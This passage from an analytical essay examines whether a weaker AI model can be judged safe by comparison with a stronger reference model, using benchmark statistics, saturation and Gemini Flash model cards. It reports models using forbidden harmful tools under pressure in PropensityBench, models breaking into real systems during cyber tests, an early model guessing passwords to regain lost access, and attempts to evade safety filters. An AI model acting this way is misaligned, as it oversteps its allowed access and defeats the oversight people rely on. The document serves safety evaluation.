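*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested what 12 models would do if they had dangerous abilities. The researchers gave each model a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, and told it that both would complete the task. They warned it not to use the harmful tool and explained the consequences. The safe tool always returned an error. If the model did not switch to the harmful tool, it received up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it, using threats such as deadlines,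 financial loss or its own replacement. The benchmark has 5,874 tests across cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or gaining resources without permission). A model's score is the percentage of tests in which it used the harmful tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure (%) | Rising pressure (%) | Rising pressure, harmless-sounding tool name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
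| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |

Under pressure, o3-mini used the harmful tool about three times as often as the stronger o3. The smaller Llama model was also worse than the larger one, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety (100 minus the score under pressure) and rating on LMArena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer.

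Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. An LMArena rating is also a rough measure of ability and would be a poor guide to skill in biology. The family comparisons are better evidence against the inference, because a single case like o3 and o3-mini is enough to show that a weaker model can have a worse propensity than a stronger one from the same company.

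Even a direct comparison of propensities may not hold in new conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 without pressure, but under pressure it used the harmful tool more than six times as often. When asked, the models almost always answered that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules does not explain such results.

Sehwag and colleagues simulated the tools and fixed the pressure messages in advance, so real tools or more responsive pressure could give different results. The tests are also unusually severe because the safe tool constantly fails. A score of 79% describes how a model behaves when the permitted method keeps failing and somebody keeps demanding a result, and doesn't mean that the model would choose harm in 79% of ordinary jobs.

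Bowen and colleagues earlier compared models' willingness to answer dangerous questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry as open questions, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. GPT-4o answered about half of them, while o1, which is stronger at reasoning, answered 10 to 15%. Both scored 70 to 75% on the original multiple-choice test, so o1 was not clearly stronger in hazardous chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on that test, about 55% and 45%, and complied about as rarely as o1. Although all of these models are now old and 39 questions is a small sample, willingness to help clearly varied for reasons other than knowledge.

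Newer and stronger models can also behave worse. In April 2025 the AI researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after further training on insecure computer code, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions substantially more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. His result is about how easily the model goes wrong, not how it behaved as released. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o, though SplxAI sells security testing and had a commercial interest in finding problems. OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" could not address either kind of problem.

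If ability and good behaviour were uncorrelated, premise 5 of the dominance inference would have no support. A positive correlation would be worse, because weaker models would then tend to behave worse than the reference models used as evidence of their safety. Jin and colleagues found some evidence of a positive correlation. Models with more knowledge tended to have better defences, with a rank correlation of 0.56, although the result was not statistically secure with only 12 models. This may be because developers put more safety work into their strongest models, or because newer models are both stronger and better trained to refuse.

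A badly behaved model does less damage if it is weak, which gives the inference some support. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure it had, yet judged its misalignment risk to be higher than that of earlier models because its rare bad actions could be much more serious. A weaker model with the same propensities would pose less risk. If a model is so weak that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried, its propensities hardly matter. But then it is safe because it is incapable, and the reference model's good behaviour adds nothing to the argument.

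### A reference that was not for general use

When a developer judges a model's risk acceptable, it usually assumes a particular setting. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. It gave access to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, did not require these restrictions. A model can therefore satisfy a company's formal policy even when the company thinks it should not release the model to everyone.

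A month later, Anthropic used Mythos Preview as an upper bound for Opus 4.8, which it released generally. On the automation of AI research, it argued that its analysis of the stronger model "bounds the case" for the weaker one. That can be a sound use of a withheld model, because whether a model is good enough to replace Anthropic's researchers depends on its ability and very little on how many people have access to it. The comparison can also be sound for new biological weapons, because Anthropic had already judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from Mythos Preview would remain low even with general release.

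Misalignment was different because Opus 4.8 was for general use, so Anthropic had to consider two risks that it had not covered for Mythos Preview. The model might undermine research at other AI companies or distort decisions inside major governments. Anthropic can monitor its own staff's use of a model far better than use by other organisations, where it rated monitoring as only a weak protection. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of any tendency to do such things, on terms of service that forbid using the model to develop rival frontier models, and on governments' caution about new technology.

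Anthropic also changed its reference for these two risks. It compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, which was already on general release, and judged that the increase in ability was too small to raise the risk significantly. This comparison reasonably matched the setting, but it was not a dominance inference, because Opus 4.8 was stronger than Opus 4.7 on most tests. No single reference model was both stronger than Opus 4.8 and already in general use. Using one model to bound ability and another to match the setting can be legitimate, but each comparison then supports only part of the conclusion.

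### When the verdict on the reference changes

A verdict can also be wrong or become outdated. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. Part of its argument was that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had also rated very low. It also relied on findings that Opus 5 scored better than earlier models on most measures of alignment and was less able than Mythos Preview to act without a monitor noticing. Monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 that had lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords.

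Three weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report that raised its overall estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In June, Anthropic had corrected the rating in the summary of the Fable 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment inside.

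The August report covers the period up to 15 July, which would exclude Opus 5, whose system card is dated 24 July. But Anthropic says its Risk Reports cover all its models at the time of publication, and Opus 5 was already out by 14 August. Whether or not the report covers Opus 5, the new rating weakens an argument that rested partly on the old one. It could still be true that Opus 5 poses no more risk than Fable 5, but the claim that the risk is very low would now need other support.

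In the same summer, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but according to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models also lacked the released versions' cyber safeguards, which is normal in such tests. Anthropic judged the behaviour to be misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents are relevant to a reference model's safety in two senses. They are evidence about propensity, and they show that a setting can be less secure than the developer believes.

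Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. During those eleven months, anyone who called one of these models safe because of its filters would have been wrong about the contractors, a large group of users.

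A mistake about a reference model affects every model that depends on it. A company that assesses ten models separately is unlikely to make the same serious mistake about all of them, but if it assesses one and infers that nine weaker ones are safe, a single mistake affects all ten. The company therefore needs a record of which models depend on which reference, so that it can reassess them when the verdict on a reference changes. The EU code sets a six-month limit for finding another reference, but a company that uses the inference informally may have no such procedure.

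### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal-risk argument, which Meta used for its Code World Model, is easy to confuse with the dominance inference because both compare a candidate with a stronger model. In the marginal-risk argument, however, the stronger model is already available and may be dangerous, and the conclusion is only that releasing the candidate makes little difference.

It can succeed where the dominance inference fails. The downloadable model from the earlier example helps with 50 out of 100 harmful requests. Suppose anyone can already download another model that helps with 80, including all of those 50. The weaker model is dangerous, but an attacker who has the stronger one gains nothing from it. Now suppose the stronger model is available only behind a filter that lets 1 request in 100 through. Publishing the weaker model would then increase the help available to attackers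 from 1 request to about 50. A stronger model is "available" in both cases, so the argument depends on how it is available, to whom, and with what safeguards.

A weaker model can also add risk by being easier to use. If the stronger model needs expensive hardware and the weaker one runs on a laptop, attackers who can't run the stronger model may be able to use the weaker one. A weaker downloadable model may add little harm today but much more after a company shuts down the stronger one or improves its filters.

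The argument also requires the stronger model to be at least as good as the candidate at every step that matters in an attack. An attacker can use several models, choosing the best one for each step. A candidate that is worse overall could complete the one step that the stronger model could not, and a comparison of average scores would miss this.

If the rule tolerates small increases, they can also add up over repeated releases. If each new model may be up to two points more capable at something dangerous than the best one already available, each release looks almost harmless, but ten in a row could raise the available capability by 20 points. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline would reveal the total increase. An absolute danger threshold would too, but the marginal-risk argument was supposed to make such a threshold unnecessary.

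The argument works much better for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker who already has a stronger model may have no use for a weaker one, in which case the weaker model adds no misuse risk. But a hospital or government office that adopts the weaker model creates a new place where a model can act badly, and the existence of a stronger model elsewhere does not reduce that risk. Adopting the weaker model could reduce risk only if it replaced a more dangerous model in the same job.

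## What "weaker on every benchmark" means in measurement

Premise 2 is that the candidate scores no higher than the reference on any benchmark in B. It looks like the easiest of the five premises to check, since it only requires comparing two columns of numbers. Many pairs of models fail it, and a pair that passes may do so because the list of benchmarks is short, the tolerance is loose, or a test is too easy to separate the two models.

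### Many pairs of models have no order

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) has 13 rows with scores for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash scored higher on ten of them, which cover coding, office work, reading charts and operating a computer. Pro scored higher on three: one version of a test of recall from long documents, the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Neither model dominates the other across all 13 rows, but either would if only the rows where it scored higher were counted.

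Being weaker on every benchmark is a partial order, which means it ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. Averaging the scores would rank every pair, but the reference model's large lead in one subject could then hide the candidate's lead in another, which might be the hazardous one.

Whoever chooses B therefore has a lot of control over the result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the July card for the next model, compares Flash with 3.1 Pro on ten rows, and Flash leads on all ten. But the card leaves out Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, two of the three tests on which Pro led in the May card. The omission may be innocent, since model cards tend to feature the work a product is meant for. Still, a regulator who saw only the July list would get a different picture of 3.1 Pro from one who saw the May list. The EU code narrows the choice by requiring benchmarks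 to be relevant to the risk, but the EU's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for the code's risk categories as still in development.

The more benchmarks there are, the less likely it is that one model leads on all of them. Suppose two equally good models are each equally likely to lead on any benchmark, and the results on different benchmarks are independent. The chance that one of them leads on all k benchmarks is then 2/2^k, which is 1 in 4 for three benchmarks and 1 in 512 for ten. In practice, a model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at the rest, which makes a clean sweep more likely. If the gaps between the two models follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 between any two benchmarks, the chance is 2/(k + 1), or about 18% for ten benchmarks and just under 10% for twenty.

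This rarity makes dominance on a long list informative. Two similar models seldom produce it by luck, so a reference model that leads on twenty varied benchmarks is probably well ahead. The benchmarks have to be varied because a second test of school arithmetic adds little information to the first.

Even a short list leaves some strong models unranked. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) describes a method for finding the models that no other model beats on every objective. With only three objectives (coding, mathematics and following instructions), the method found three such models, so none of them could act as a reference for either of the others. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) reports a similar problem with older machine-learning methods. Only two pairs of methods could be ranked under a strict criterion that compares whole distributions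 of scores. More pairs became comparable when the criterion allowed small violations, and allowing them is also the obvious fix for premise 2.

### Twenty noisy comparisons

A benchmark score is an estimate, because the questions are a sample of those the benchmark could have contained. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is about √(s(1 − s)/n). The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 70% and 72% on a 500-question test, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. On a 40-problem test where both models solve about a quarter, it is nearly 10 points, or four problems. Cybench, the set of hacking problems that Meta used for Code World Model, has 40 problems, so the model's three-problem lead over Llama 4 Maverick was within one standard error.

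The table gives the probability that a candidate passes each of two rules. The strict rule requires it to score lower than the reference. The forgiving rule also accepts it if it scores higher by up to two standard errors. The benchmarks are independent, and the candidate's true position is the same on all of them.

| Candidate's true position | Strict rule, one benchmark | Strict rule, all 20 | Forgiving rule, one benchmark | Forgiving rule, all 20 |
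|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker by 2 standard errors | 0.98 | 0.63 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Weaker by 1 | 0.84 | 0.03 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Equal | 0.50 | about 1 in a million | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Stronger by 1 | 0.16 | almost 0 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Stronger by 2 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.50 | about 1 in a million |

The strict rule is close to useless for models of similar strength. A candidate that is truly weaker on every benchmark by one standard error still fails 97% of the time, because chance puts its score ahead on at least one. A company that wants to use the comparison will therefore want to let the candidate score slightly higher on some benchmarks.

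Tolerating small leads does little harm if the candidate is stronger on all 20 benchmarks, since it will probably exceed the tolerance on at least one. The safety risk comes from a candidate that is well behind on 19 benchmarks but ahead on one that measures a hazard. If its true lead on that benchmark is one standard error, it passes 84% of the time, and if the lead is two standard errors, it still passes half the time. On a 40-problem hacking test, two standard errors is almost 20 percentage points.

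If the errors on the 20 benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, a candidate that is truly weaker by one standard error passes the strict rule on all 20 with a probability of about 0.35, compared with 0.03 for independent errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.84, the same as for a single benchmark. Correlation therefore helps candidates that are truly weaker, but it also means that twenty agreeing results may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a test of dominance over several measures that accounts for this dependence.

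Sampling errors should be mostly independent across benchmarks with different questions. Shared errors are more likely to come from the testing procedure, and they can be much larger. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that picks out a model's final answer, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%. If a fault like that lowered the candidate's scores on all 20 benchmarks, the results would not be 20 independent pieces of evidence that it is weaker.

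Published scores can also change when the model has not. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.3% on a test of command-line work in Google's May card and 73.8% in the July card, although both cards list the same testing software. 3.5 Flash scored 76.2% in both, so its lead over Pro shrank from 5.9 points to 2.4.

### The two margins in the EU code

The EU code deals with noise in two passages that have opposite effects. The first requires the candidate's scores to be lower than or equal to the reference's "within a negligible margin of error", which allows a candidate to score slightly higher. In the next paragraph, Samwald and colleagues tell companies to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which should count against a candidate that scores only slightly lower.

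Suppose the candidate scores 71% and the reference 70% on a 500-question test. The one-point lead is much smaller than the standard error of 2.9 points, so the candidate could pass under the first margin. But the 95% confidence interval for its true lead runs from about −4.6 to +6.6 points. A company applying the second margin would have to reject the candidate, unless a lead of six or seven points would not matter.

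Noise has opposite effects under the two readings. If "margin of error" means whatever error the test has, a smaller and noisier benchmark makes it easier to excuse the candidate's higher score. If it means a safety margin, the same benchmark makes it harder for the candidate to pass. A company that relied on the first clause alone would have some reason to prefer bad benchmarks. The word "negligible" may be there to prevent this. If so, a test with an error of several points is too noisy for the comparison, and the company has to find a better one.

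The code's allowance for minor increases suggests a way to reconcile the two. A company could first decide how large an increase it can disregard, based only on the risk, not on the noise. It could then use the safety margin to make sure that the true increase is no larger than that. Statisticians already have a procedure that works this way.

### What a non-inferiority test would require

Medical researchers run non-inferiority trials to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one, and the US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) gives guidance on them. For the dominance inference, the developer has to show the reverse, that the candidate is not much better than the safe model at something hazardous.

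The test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as a margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out a version for comparing two methods, in which the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval has to be below the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result fits both true equivalence and a test too small to detect anything. It recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and tying it to something of substance. For a hazard benchmark, the obvious choice is some fraction of the distance between the reference and the danger threshold.

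With a margin of 2 points and the same 500-question test, the candidate would have to score at least 3.6 points below the reference to pass. A candidate whose true lead was exactly 2 points would pass 2.5% of the time. Requiring a pass on each of 20 benchmarks does not increase the risk of passing a candidate that is too strong, because a candidate that is too strong on one benchmark must still pass that benchmark.

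A demanding rule can fail candidates that really are weaker. To have a 90% chance of passing all 20 independent tests, a candidate would have to be about 11 points weaker on every one. If each benchmark had 5,000 questions, about 2 points would be enough. So for weaker models to usually pass a demanding rule, a company needs much larger benchmarks than the ones used for many hazards today.

Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce the number of questions needed. The error then depends on how often only one of the two models is right. Singh applied this method to compressed models, which are smaller copies that developers make to save memory. Certifying that a copy is within a margin m of the original takes about 6.18 × d/m² questions, where d is the share of questions on which only one model is right, and both d and m are fractions. This assumes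 that the two models are truly equal and that the test should succeed 80% of the time. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median d was 0.12, so a 2-point margin (m = 0.02) would take 1,855 questions, and a 1-point margin would take four times as many. Two separately trained models probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy. If d were 0.30, a 2-point margin would take about 4,600 questions.

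Few developers set a numerical margin in advance, even when the two models are nearly identical. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had done so. Models with the same score can also differ in what they can do. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the scores were identical, there were some questions that only one model got right. Many of those differences may be close to chance, so requiring dominance on every question would be unreasonable. But dominance in total scores doesn't mean that the reference can do everything the candidate can.

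Another option is to require a gap so large that noise hardly matters. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the frontier, counts a model as safe to deploy only if it meets several conditions, including scoring "substantially lower" than human experts and the frontier models of early 2024 on cheap tests of hazard-related skills. This margin errs toward caution, and a model within a point or two of the reference would not qualify.

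### Tests that no longer separate the models

Saturation makes premise 2 easier to satisfy because it shrinks the score gap between models of different ability. Suppose the reference scores 97% on a benchmark and the candidate 98%. Their odds of success are about 32 to 1 and 49 to 1. A simple model from educational testing assumes that the ratio between two test-takers' odds stays the same as tasks get harder. On that assumption, if harder tasks cut the reference's score to 50%, the candidate would score about 60%, so a one-point gap near the ceiling can correspond to a ten-point gap on harder tasks.

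Noise could easily hide that one-point difference. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the reference would tie or beat the candidate in nearly one run in five, and either result counts as "no higher". If both models reach 100%, the candidate can never break dominance on that benchmark, however much stronger it becomes. A company could make B look more impressive by adding any number of such tests, though they would provide no more information.

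In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise on 60 language benchmarks, many of them from developers' own reports. On 29 of the 60, the gap was small enough to count as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. The increase with age was not statistically significant on its own, but when they analysed all the factors together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with larger benchmarks saturating less.

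The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that 10,000 questions counted as 100. This makes the noise look much larger. When they used the real number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same category of saturation. Their index can also be high when all the top models are stuck at a low score, well short of the benchmark's ceiling. However, other evidence also suggests that benchmarks are saturating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier models had gained 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, and that tests meant to stay difficult for years were saturating in months.

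Saturation is a problem mainly when both models are strong and close to each other, as they often are when a company releases a cheaper model shortly after its best one. If a candidate scores 60% where the reference scores 98%, the benchmark still separates them clearly.

Medical trials can have the same weakness. Statisticians say that a trial lacks assay sensitivity if it could not tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, explains that such a trial will probably fail to show that a new drug is better, but may well "show" that the drug is no worse. The result alone does not reveal the fault. To reduce the problem, the European Medicines Agency suggests adding a placebo group where possible, so that researchers can check whether the trial detects a difference that should be there.

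The company could check benchmarks in a similar way, by also testing a third model known to be stronger than the reference. If a benchmark fails to rank that model above the reference, it could not be relied on to rank a dangerous candidate above the reference either, and the company should drop it from B. There may be no such model if the reference is the strongest available, in which case the company needs harder questions.

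### Scores higher than the skill behind them

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can partly remember them. Its effect on the dominance inference depends on which model is contaminated. Suppose the reference would score 70% on fresh questions and the candidate 75%. If the reference has seen some of the answers and scores 80%, it appears to dominate a candidate that is actually stronger. If the candidate has seen them instead, it looks stronger than it is, and at worst the company runs a safety test it could have skipped.

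The candidate is usually the newer model, so its training data may include more published answers, which would make the harmless error more common. But a company might filter benchmark questions out of the candidate's data after failing to do so for the reference, and that improvement would make the comparison less safe.

Training towards a benchmark can have the same effect without any leaked answers. A company may train its flagship model on thousands of practice problems in the style of popular tests, which can raise its scores more than its underlying skill. If the candidate gets the same training, the inflation should mostly cancel out, but a candidate built for another purpose may get none of it and will then look weaker relative to the flagship than it really is.

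There is clearer evidence that both problems exist than of how large they are. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including contamination, wrong answers, ambiguous questions and unstable test conditions. The affected benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older (51.5 months on average, against 30.9), so it is hard to say what caused what. Older benchmarks may be more saturated because developers have spent longer optimising for them. Akhtar and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation but don't claim to have proved it.

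They also cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark on which Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI found that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the relevant code during training rather than general coding ability. Many of the tasks that models often failed also had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Whichever model leads on such a benchmark, the lead is weak evidence that it is more capable.

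Keeping questions secret can help prevent leaks. The four private benchmarks in the study were no less saturated than the 56 public ones, though four is a small sample. Developers can also learn a test's style without seeing its questions. The best protection for the dominance inference is probably a set of questions written after both models finished training.

### Small steps that add up

Small increases can add up in the dominance inference, as they can in the marginal-risk argument. Suppose a company finds model B no stronger, within the tolerance, than a fully tested model A, and later compares C with B, then D with C. In the invented case where the reference was 20 points below the danger threshold, ten tolerated increases of two points would reach it.

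Because of noise, such a series can pass even when every step follows a statistical rule. Suppose each of ten successive models is truly better than the one before by half a standard error, and the company allows gaps of up to two standard errors and reruns both models for each comparison. Each model then has a 0.93 probability of passing, and the probability that all ten pass is 0.50. The tenth model is five standard errors stronger than the original, or about 14 points on the 500-question test. Under the same rule, it would pass a direct comparison with the original only about 1 time in 700.

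In medicine, this kind of drift, in which treatments get gradually worse, is called biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes how drug B can pass as no worse than A, and C as no worse than B, while small losses build up unnoticed. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves, whose manufacturers may test each generation only against the previous one. Careless trials make biocreep worse. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug no worse can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, because the switching makes the two groups more alike. Careless testing of AI models could lead to the same error by making the candidate and the reference look more alike than they are.

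For migraine drugs, the proposed remedy is to base the margin partly on the original drug's results against a placebo. For AI models, the equivalent is to compare every new model with the last one that went through full testing, however many releases have come out since. METR's template does something similar by fixing its comparison at the frontier of early 2024. The EU code may have a similar effect if a model that skipped part of its assessment cannot become the reference for another.

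### Gemini Flash from 3.5 to 3.8

Google's Flash models of 2026 are a real series of this kind. Google built 3.5 Flash from 3 Flash, 3.6 from 3.5, 3.7 from 3.6 and 3.8 from 3.7, but the safety comparisons did not follow this sequence. The table also includes Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from a separate branch. The 3.1 Pro scores given for it come from the July card for 3.6 Flash.

| Model and date | Model that had the full safety test | Benchmark scores against that model | Separate hazard test |
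|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash, May | 3.1 Pro | 10 higher, 3 lower | Cyber |
| 3.6 Flash, July | 3.1 Pro | 10 higher | Cyber |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite, July | 3.1 Pro | 1 higher, 1 tied, 7 lower | None mentioned |
| 3.7 Flash, August | 3.7 Flash itself | No comparison needed | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash, September | 3.7 Flash | Better at software engineering and office work | None mentioned |

No model in the table was more than one comparison away from a full test, which is good protection against drift. Google compared 3.6 Flash directly with 3.1 Pro, not with 3.5 Flash, and then tested 3.7 Flash in full before using it as the next reference.

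In none of the comparisons was the candidate model weaker than the reference model on every published benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) comes closest, with a higher score than 3.1 Pro only on a test of office work. Gemini 3.6 Flash is the opposite case, because it outperforms 3.1 Pro on all ten benchmarks in its July model card, even though the card calls 3.1 Pro Google's most generally capable model. On a test of long software projects, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%.

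Google made a narrower argument. It said its assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in the areas its safety framework covers, and concluded that the Flash models were unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level, its term for a danger threshold. This could be right, since a model can improve at office work without becoming more dangerous. But the framework also covers the automation of AI research, and 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Google doesn't explain in the card why it considered this 21-point lead immaterial, or how large a lead would have been material.

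The full test in August largely supported Google's conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached none of the critical levels, nor any of the additional "tracked" levels in the framework's April 2026 version. Because 3.7 Flash outscored 3.6 Flash on 18 of 20 rows, its test results are decent evidence that 3.6 Flash was below the critical levels too. The exceptions were two versions of a chart-reading test, on which 3.7 Flash scored 0.7 points lower. Under the strict rule, those two results would rule out the comparison.

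The same test also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a result the earlier comparisons had not reported. This threshold is set below the critical level to warn that a model is approaching it. Some of the experts who tested the model got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mention an earlier alert only for cyberattacks, the only area where Google ran separate tests. If the weapons alert was new, either of those models might have reached that threshold before 3.7 Flash, and comparing them with 3.1 Pro did not show which model did so first.

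A reference model close to a threshold leaves less room for error. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for 3.7 Flash, which had reached the alert thresholds for both weapons and cyberattacks. In May and July, Google had tested the new model separately for cyberattacks because of a cyber alert. The September card mentions no separate test for either hazard, only Google's finding that 3.8 Flash had made no material advance.

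## Whether dangerous skills follow general ability

In its case for the Flash models, Google assumed that a model can improve at coding and office work without becoming more dangerous. The dominance inference relies instead on premise 4, that a model cannot be more dangerous without also scoring higher on some benchmark in B. Read literally, this premise is almost certainly false for any short list of benchmarks. But a defender can rely on a looser version, that dangerous skills mostly rise and fall with general ability, and the evidence for that is fairly good.

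### One large factor

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a model's mathematics score helps a great deal in guessing its coding score. Principal component analysis measures how closely the scores move together. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, called the first component, and calculates what share of the variance (the overall spread of the scores) this sum accounts for. With 12 benchmarks and a great many models, the share would be about 8%, or one twelfth, if the benchmarks were unrelated, and 100% if they all ranked and spaced the models identically. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the part of each score specific to one benchmark. In both methods, a model's general ability is its position on the largest common dimension.

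Early studies disagreed about whether one such dimension was enough. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors overlapped, and all three rose with model size. But training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, so a change that improved one ability could harm another. The sample was small for this method, and the fit was poor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) instead found a single strong factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests.

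Most later work also found one dominant dimension. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured general ability so they could test whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything else. The research organisation Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, analysed its own large collection of scores. Three studies from 2026 cover newer models or more tasks: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues' *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

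| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
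| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares indicate how closely a typical skill follows general ability. If the first component accounts for a share v of the variance, a typical benchmark has a correlation of about √v with it, which is about 0.9 for a share of 80% and 0.7 for a share of 50%.

The shortest list of benchmarks gives the highest share, and Epoch AI's much more varied list gives the lowest. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test batteries that cover too few of the relevant abilities. If so, a large general factor may partly reflect a narrow choice of tests. That would matter because ordinary batteries often leave out dangerous skills.

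Comparing models released years apart also inflates the factor. Models from 2025 beat models from 2020 at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from his data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The smaller figure is more relevant to a company comparing two models released a few months apart, and it still implies a typical correlation of nearly 0.9 between a benchmark and the component.

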